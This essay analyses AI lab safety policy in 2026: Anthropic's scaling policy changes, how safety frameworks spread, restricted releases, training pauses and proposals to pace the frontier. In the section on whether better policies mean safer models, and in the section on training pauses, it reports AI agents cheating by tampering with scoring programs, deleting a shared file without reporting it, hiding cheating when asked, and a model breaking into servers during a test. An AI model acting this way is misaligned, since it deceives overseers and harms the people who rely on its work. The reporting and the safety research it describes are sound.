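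In his second post, on the details of the policy, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic no longer has to pass a safety check before it releases a model. He also wants the company to commit to keeping the practical ability to pause. He reads the policy as saying that if Anthropic is in the lead, "then and only then they commit to safety". That goes slightly too far, since Anthropic also promises to delay when all its relevant competitors are careful, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve releases. But he is right that, outside the situations in Appendix A, no stated level of risk would oblige the company to stop.

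The earlier texts give some support to both men. The 2024 exception was a real warning, as Karnofsky says. But in version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its old policy had committed it to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description leaves out the exception, so it is understandable that outsiders also read the promise as unconditional.

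Some people had never expected Anthropic to pause. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an essay written before the change, argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the company probably wouldn't do so in practice. A commenter in *Parv Mahajan's Shortform* wrote that almost nobody in his circle thought Anthropic would pause unless it was clearly ahead. He found the change at least somewhat defensible, but said that he and others now trusted the company's decisions less.

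*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. GovAI also values the new public risk reports, although they rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its safeguards, but they could just as easily copy its exceptions, and GovAI's main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

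The race models suggest another possible downside. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly. A promise to pause unconditionally could have slowed OpenAI and Google only if they believed it. The public dispute offers little evidence of whether they did, because it took place mostly among Anthropic's staff, its critics and potential employees.

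### A short promise without conditions

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, even though it gives Anthropic more influence over other companies. He promises that, whatever rivals do, Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

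In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's promise of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Fourteen days is about a seventh of the median lead on Epoch AI's index. However, an evaluator inside the company could check whether Anthropic had kept the promise without judging how far ahead it was.

Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Ninety days would use up nearly all of a typical lead if only one company had to wait, but no frontier developer would fall behind the others by obeying a law that applied to all of them.

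In late November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although Appendix A did not clearly require it and OpenAI had roughly caught up by then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on how fast AI research should go.

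## Whether rivals copied safety practices, and why

Even a lab with a short lead could do a lot of good if other companies adopted its methods. Safety frameworks are the best test of whether this happens, because companies publish them on known dates. GovAI names Anthropic as the first company to publish one.

### How the frameworks spread

| Date | What happened | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
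| December 2023 | OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework | None |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework, and companies at a summit in Seoul promised to write their own | None |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published frameworks or drafts | None |
| July 2025 | The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signing is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act |
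| September 2025 | California's governor signed SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signed the RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |

By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had safety frameworks, and GovAI says many of them based theirs on Anthropic's. GovAI also says the frameworks gave lawmakers in California, New York and the EU a foundation to build on. Karnofsky had hoped that a lab's internal policies would serve as drafts for regulation, and Anthropic's apparently did.

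OpenAI ranked first on Epoch AI's index on every date in the table, so Anthropic's idea spread without Anthropic having a capability lead. Anthropic was not close to the lead by today's standards. In September 2023 it was still five months away from matching GPT-4, whereas the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the frontier.

Anthropic may still have needed to be near the front. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects frontier companies to set the benchmark for everyone else because they tend to lead in capability, market share and resources. Anthropic led in none of these in 2023, but it was one of the few companies training roughly frontier-class models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.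 Anthropic took 352 days to match GPT-4, so it would have met that definition by about two weeks.

### Whether governments caused it

Government pressure could explain much of the same record. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised the White House they would test their AI systems before release. That autumn, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies ahead of its summit at Bletchley Park. The companies that signed up in Seoul agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

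The timing fits this explanation well. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in the month of the deadline. They would have had no reason to wait 17 months and then publish almost together if they had simply liked Anthropic's idea. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit opened. OpenAI had no deadline, but it published only about six weeks after the Bletchley summit.

Government pressure doesn't explain what the companies wrote, though. Governments probably made companies publish something, and Anthropic's policy gave them something to imitate.

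Pressure without penalties also did not work on every company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found frameworks from 12 companies that had made the Seoul promise and named six others that had not kept it: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

When a lab restricts a release after a rival has done so, the reason may be government pressure rather than imitation. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, and that summer OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". The US government had asked OpenAI to limit the preview so that officials could assess the model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 too.

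### How thorough the copies are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, then took a weighted average. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33 percent. The other ten companies scored between 8 and 24 percent. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. They also measure only what companies wrote down, which companies don't always follow. xAI, for example, had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

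A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 companies had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. Most companies have therefore not copied good examples that were already public.

More companies explained how they make decisions than set up dedicated oversight. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But only Anthropic clearly had a senior officer in charge of its framework, a post it had promised to create in 2023. Three others scored 25 percent for something similar, and the remaining eight scored zero. Ten companies scored zero on having an oversight body outside the board, like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

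Karnofsky expected competitors to adopt safeguards once they were cheap enough. A safety officer costs roughly one salary, so expense can't have deterred the other companies. A more likely reason is that executives don't want to give a colleague the power to delay a release.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written policies. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety tests, research, incidents and whistleblower protections. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, and Meta with a D+. The other five each got a D− or an F.

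The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the graders are known for worrying about advanced AI. These concerns might make the grades harsher, but they don't obviously favour one developer over another.

OpenAI came out ahead of Anthropic in one area, risk assessment, because it tested for a wider range of dangers and used more varied outside testers. A safety-focused lab should hope that rivals overtake it on safety, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons for testing more.

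### Four ways a practice can spread

| Route | What it would produce | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap imitation | Companies adopt a practice without a deadline and leave out the parts that constrain them | OpenAI published within three months, and most frameworks lack independent oversight |
| Law | Companies act before deadlines, and exempt companies do less | Five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached |
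| Staff who change jobs | A company adopts a practice soon after hiring people who used it elsewhere | The best-known moves went from OpenAI to Anthropic |
| Customer demand | Companies that sell mainly to businesses have the best frameworks | Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, came last with 8 percent |

Customer demand is the least supported explanation for the frameworks. Microsoft and Amazon both scored only 18 percent, even though they sell to more large organisations than almost anyone. The effect of staff moves is harder to judge. Anthropic's founders could not have carried its framework to OpenAI, since they had left OpenAI before the framework existed, but less prominent employees may have taken ideas with them when they changed companies. Comparing a company's drafts from before and after it hired someone from a rival would help settle this.

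California's law could help show whether companies adopt safety practices because of legal requirements or for other reasons. It requires developers to publish a framework only if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. If companies just below the revenue threshold improve their frameworks as much as companies just above it, the law probably isn't the cause. But so few companies are near the threshold that the comparison could only be suggestive.

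The law may also discourage ambitious promises. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a vague framework is safer than a precise one. The fine is small for a company like Anthropic, which took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, but a public finding that a company broke its word could cost it more.

Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues graded its voluntary policy because that was more comprehensive. In this case, at least, the law secured less than the company had already promised voluntarily. The EU code is stricter about frameworks because it sets criteria that each signatory's must meet.

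### Whether better policies mean safer models

Safety frameworks are worth copying only if they change what companies build. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

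The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
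| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, which fits their high marks for safety policy. But a company's policy can be a poor guide to how a particular model behaves. Google DeepMind has one framework, yet Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, so a buyer would learn more from the test than from the framework.

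Customers also notice when models cheat, so all developers have a commercial reason to fix it. Cheating matters for safety too. In research that Anthropic published in August, as described by InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Rivals can use that finding without adopting any of Anthropic's rules.

Customers have less to gain from safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Gray Swan tests these safeguards by trying to trick models into helping. Its attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the success rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. The gap between Google and OpenAI is smaller here than on cheating, so something other than customer demand has probably pushed both companies to build these safeguards. Two models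 are too few to show whether it was law, government pressure or a competitor's example.

### Influence from outside the frontier

Organisations that don't train frontier models have also shaped these safety practices. When Anthropic published its 2023 policy, it thanked METR for important ideas. If METR had offered those ideas to a different company, a similar policy might have appeared without Anthropic.

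SaferAI helped the Emirati technology company G42 write its framework, which then came third in the ranking by Stelling and colleagues, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The rank deserves some suspicion because SaferAI was grading a document it had worked on. But G42 did promise specific measures that most other companies had not, including yearly external audits and a formal risk committee.

No other company had a comparable committee by late 2025. Hardly any had copied Anthropic's safety officer either, so being at the frontier doesn't seem to guarantee that rivals will copy a practice they don't want. The comparison is a little unfair to G42 because its framework was newer.

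Outsiders are better placed than developers to compare AI companies, because a lab has an interest in how it ranks against its competitors. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

Outsiders lack guaranteed access. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, GovAI and SaferAI, write that developers can strongly influence when assessments using confidential information take place, what they cover and whether they are published. In January 2026 they proposed regular audits by independent experts with deep access to companies' private records.

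*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. It is unclear whether the proposal prompted this. Anthropic had also begun letting evaluators work inside the company, which at least showed officials that the idea was practical.

### Whether the weakening spread too

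If rivals copy Anthropic's safety commitments, they may also copy its decisions to weaken them. GovAI raised this concern in March 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause. By July, the Future of Life Institute had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

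OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all loosened their safety policies before Anthropic changed its own in February 2026, so the dates don't support a simple story in which Anthropic gave way and the others followed. OpenAI added its exception for careless competitors in April 2025. That August, xAI removed specific danger thresholds that had been in its draft, weakened a promise of outside testing, and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Grok 4, released the month before, had already passed the draft's thresholds for hacking. In September, Google DeepMind began allowing itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models.

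However, Anthropic had widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024, six months before OpenAI adopted a similar one. The exception may have spread as the framework did, since companies readily copy clauses that give them more freedom, or each company may have wanted a way out for its own reasons.

Anthropic explained its 2026 change at length, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports that cover some models it uses only internally and give its reasons for going ahead. GovAI wrote in March that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. If others start, it will be hard to know whether they are copying Anthropic, because California and the EU now require reports with similar contents, though not necessarily public ones.

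### What reaches new entrants

Cheap entry would bring in more companies like the ones below, which are newcomers, open-weight developers or both. The grades are from the Future of Life Institute's July index.

| Developer | Published framework | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | D | D− |
| Z.ai | No | D− | F |
| Alibaba | No | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
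| Mistral | No | F | F |

Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December, was not one of the nine companies in the index.

The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. It credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. So these companies have adopted a few safety practices even without a framework. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so they may do more in private.

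Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some safeguards. Ball notes that open-weight developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that anyone with the weights can remove the protections, often at little cost. Neither another lab's example nor a law can make those protections permanent. But an open-weight developer can still test a model before release and publish its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Nvidia releases open-weight models and has a framework, although a thin one.

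Mistral has signed the EU code, which requires signatories to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A company can therefore have a framework that the public hasn't seen.

Which developers a safety law covers depends on its threshold. California and New York use the same revenue threshold, which exempts a new company until it becomes large. Such a company could train a dangerous model and undercut a careful competitor before it had to publish anything. The EU instead presumes that its stricter rules apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, including open-weight models on the European market, regardless of the developer's revenue.

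Ball objects to thresholds of this kind because computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed line will eventually cover small companies that can't afford to comply. He would regulate large developers as companies rather than regulate each model. That would be easier on newcomers but, like a revenue threshold, it would not cover any small company that managed to build a dangerous model.

Three bills before the US Congress in December 2026 would close more of that gap. Each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them.

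So far, the example of careful labs has led new entrants to do little more than publish a policy and disclose some information, and xAI weakened its policy within six months. G42 promised external audits before any law required them, but it doesn't compete at the frontier, so a delay would hurt it less. No newcomer competing for the lead has voluntarily given an independent body the power to stop a release. If entering the field became cheap, a careful lab's example would probably lead many newcomers to write a policy, but only a law that covered small companies would make them delay a release.

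## What happened when leading labs held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed releases or training in 2026, although no law made them do so.

| Start | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview | 63 days |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its newest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
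| September | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Until it had better safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

### Claude Mythos Preview

The April case comes closest to testing the time premise, the claim that a leading lab can use its lead for safety work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had anything as good. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards.

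Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to estimate how far ahead Mythos Preview was. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was about three months ahead of the trend. The trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November and GPT-5.5's level in late July, so by this measure Anthropic was about three and a half months ahead of OpenAI.

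Some people had argued that the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and that others used tests too easy to separate strong models. The UK government's AISI also found a step up from earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz accepted that the model was dangerous but thought it fitted the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. If he is right, the lead came largely from training a bigger model, which any rival with enough chips could also do.

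It is uncertain when a rival caught up. Epoch AI still rated Mythos Preview well ahead on 11 June. On 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking in its safety framework. The announcement suggests that Anthropic's lead in hacking lasted between two and five months, though it doesn't directly compare Astra with Mythos Preview.

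The date for open-weight models is even less certain. In October, the best of them at hacking matched closed models from March or April, six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview dates from April but was far better than other models of the time, so this lag doesn't show whether any open-weight model had matched it by October.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations. A flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the update, so the number fixed would be a better measure of success. In its April announcement, Anthropic confirmed fixes for three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been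 in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 organisations and found that the number exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and the organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on older models. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners.

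Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was turning known flaws into working attacks. This makes the restriction easier to justify, because it kept the new ability from attackers while defenders worked through a backlog of flaws. Older models could have helped find those flaws, so some of the defensive work didn't have to wait for a frontier lab.

Two months was not enough time for some organisations to prepare. On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by AI, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk. A large software company can scan its own code within weeks of getting access, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers to publish fixes, and then has to install them on equipment it can't easily switch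 off.

### What the restriction cost Anthropic

The direct costs were small. The $100 million in credits was less than 1 percent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, and the company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Across the business, computing for customers cost 15 percent of what they paid. If the same was true of this model, the credits would have cost Anthropic about $15 million to provide.

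The larger cost would be sales Anthropic missed by not releasing the model to everyone. Its best public models trailed OpenAI's for most of the restriction, while a private one had the highest coding scores of any model. Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled. It might have grown faster with a general release, but Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to serve many more customers.

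Anthropic also gained from the programme. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. The programme also gave Anthropic closer ties to some of the world's largest software companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices. The Mythos case is evidence that a lab with a lead of a few months can withstand the commercial effects of about two months of caution, at least when demand for its other models is growing quickly.

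### When two labs find the same kind of secret

A lab that withholds a model can't stop others from making the same discoveries. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models "in recent months", researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government, and neither would publish its methods or say exactly when it made its discoveries. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

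In July, by contrast, Anthropic had been open about what Mythos Preview could do against cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack threatened any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both without helping criminals.

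How long silence protects people depends on how many others are looking. Suppose a lab with a good enough model takes m months on average to find a particular weakness and is equally likely to succeed in any month. If n other labs are looking, the first of them will find it after an average of:

m / n

If m is 12 months, one lab's silence causes an average delay of a year when one other lab is looking, but only three months when four are. Low entry costs shorten the delay by raising n, and short leads shorten it because followers soon have models good enough to start looking. A second lab that also keeps quiet doesn't count towards n, so when Anthropic and OpenAI both stay silent, the delay lasts until a third party makes the same discovery and either discloses it or uses it to attack.

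This supports one part of the case for safety-focused labs. A careless developer in either company's place might have published the attack or failed to protect it from theft. But the episode also shows the limits of having only one careful lab, because Anthropic's discretion would have achieved little without OpenAI's.

It is unclear from the statement how close the two discoveries were. The companies may have broken different algorithms, and may have done so months apart. The word "separately" also doesn't rule out a common influence, since both companies read the same research and Anthropic's July results may have encouraged others to look.

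Even a vague announcement helps other searchers a little. They now know that weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, and they can rule out the post-quantum standards, the newer encryption that the US government recommends. Complete silence would have given everyone else no reason to hurry. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that operators still have to judge for themselves whether they are at risk, because no one has named an affected algorithm. The government's messages were also hard to reconcile. On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", but it also signed a statement with two other bodies saying they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

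Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, about seven months after the statement. The reason to hurry, according to the statement, is that "American labs are not the only research labs." Amodei puts American labs' usual lead over Chinese ones at no more than six to 12 months. On those figures, the companies could finish just in time, although part of the lead had already passed before the announcement. Organisations with older equipment will probably take longer.

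### Pauses in training

OpenAI first paused training after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July. 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI resumed some of the work in August but kept its largest planned run on hold. It also added monitoring, which it estimated would take about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

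OpenAI held back while in a weak commercial position. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, far less than Anthropic's, and its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. So a lab can hold back without spare profits, at least for a few weeks. Computing power was also scarce. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause costs less when a company can use the idle chips to serve waiting customers.

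OpenAI paused training again in September and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI worried about unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI kept its place at the frontier after both pauses. It held the record on Epoch AI's index until November, when Anthropic took it, and OpenAI soon caught up. But Altman said in August that the pause would affect more distant releases, so some of the harm to OpenAI's position may not appear until 2027.

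Anthropic then postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a little under half of the median lead on Epoch AI's index. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and his 14-day waiting period.

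Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause sets a lab back or suits its existing plans. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training. Readers quoted by 刘 suspected that labs might use safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Evaluators inside a company could check, which is one reason Amodei wants every frontier lab to let them in.

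Anthropic's delay followed OpenAI's two pauses, which is consistent with restraint spreading between labs. But both companies were also reacting to the same incidents and to pressure from the same government. There were few pauses, and none is known to have lasted more than a few months, so they can't show whether one lab's restraint causes another's or what a lab would lose by holding back for a year.

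### Agreeing on a limit

By September, the heads of both companies wanted rivals to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each company first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to include authoritarian states. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for people to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that even an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

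Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but argues that the industry should not regulate itself. He points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race. A limit on everyone's progress can preserve the leader's advantage, so rivals and customers have reason to be suspicious even if the leader is sincere.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, notes that OpenAI has not set the first threshold or decided how a lab would pass it.

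Labs that share a limit need to measure it the same way. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words.

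Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The year's pauses illustrate his last point. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore restrict the kind of training that Anthropic put off in November, but would have much less effect on the kind that OpenAI stopped in August. A lab at the limit could keep improving its models by putting its computing power into reinforcement learning.

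Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that jointly delay better products may be doing what it exists to prevent, whatever their motives. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had argued that safety work need not wait for one.

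The lawsuit's claims are unproven, but the prospect of similar suits could discourage companies from discussing limits, especially precise ones. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of this problem, because companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a private agreement. It could also cover companies that would never have signed such an agreement.

### How many developers an agreement has to cover

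If the leading labs pause and others continue, the frontier stands still only until the nearest outsider reaches it. A one-year pause by the leading American labs would therefore delay the frontier by about three months if Moonshot stayed out and kept its usual pace, and Moonshot would set the frontier after that. The delay would be seven months if the lag were Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023, and one month if a frontier lab one month behind the leader refused to join.

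Adding a signatory extends the delay only by the gap between that developer and the next one behind it. If, for example, entry is costly and the followers trail the leaders by three and nine months, an agreement that includes the nearer follower delays the frontier by nine months instead of three. If entry is cheap and followers trail by three, four, five and six months, including the nearest one adds only a month, and three of them must sign to delay the frontier by six months. The agreement may also have to include companies that didn't exist when the talks began.

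Each new signature also makes staying out more attractive, because the last company still improving its models could soon have the best ones and win customers from all the others. One careless company can undo the restraint of many others, as with the promises in Anthropic's Appendix A.

Short leads alone are less of a problem for an agreement than cheap entry, which increases the number of companies that must sign. If four companies overtake one another every few months but a fifth would need years to catch up, only those four need to sign. They may even find it easier to agree, because none would be giving up a large lead.

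An agreement might not need every follower's consent if governments can limit followers' access to chips. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China, and Mowshowitz lists three bills he supports for this purpose, which cover chip security among other things. Chip controls would constrain companies that need huge data centres more than those that can cheaply improve a downloaded model.

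### Whether followers would slow down too

Followers that rely on distillation and borrowed methods may not be able to keep their usual pace once the leaders stop producing better models.

They wouldn't slow down immediately, though. The models that the leaders have already released are still ahead, and a follower can copy those until it catches up. Suppose the leaders stop for P months, the nearest outsider is L months behind, and after catching up it moves at a fraction s of the frontier's normal speed. If P is longer than L, the frontier falls behind its normal schedule by this many months:

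L + (1 − s) × (P − L)

For a pause of one year, this gives:

| Nearest outsider's lag | Keeps its usual speed | Slows to half speed | Slows to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 7.5 months | 9.8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.5 months | 10.8 months |

If followers depend heavily on the leaders, an agreement among a few companies could achieve much more than their lead suggests. It would achieve less if followers hired the leaders' frustrated researchers or attracted investors who wanted faster progress. The formula also wouldn't apply to a frontier lab that refused to sign, because it already does its own research.

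Leaders can also slow followers before they catch up, by making distillation harder or keeping their best models private. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation significantly harder for Chinese companies, which have started to fall behind as a result. His opinion fits Epoch AI's finding that the gap between open and closed models has widened slightly, but better methods at the leading labs could also explain the change.

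Anthropic's training delay may provide some evidence in 2027 of how much Moonshot relies on copying Claude. If it relies heavily on copying, its progress should slow once it has caught up with the models Anthropic released before the delay. But Moonshot could also learn from OpenAI's models, and new limits on distillation could slow it at the same time. A clearer test would need all the leading labs to stop for longer than their lead over the nearest follower, and none has yet agreed to do that.
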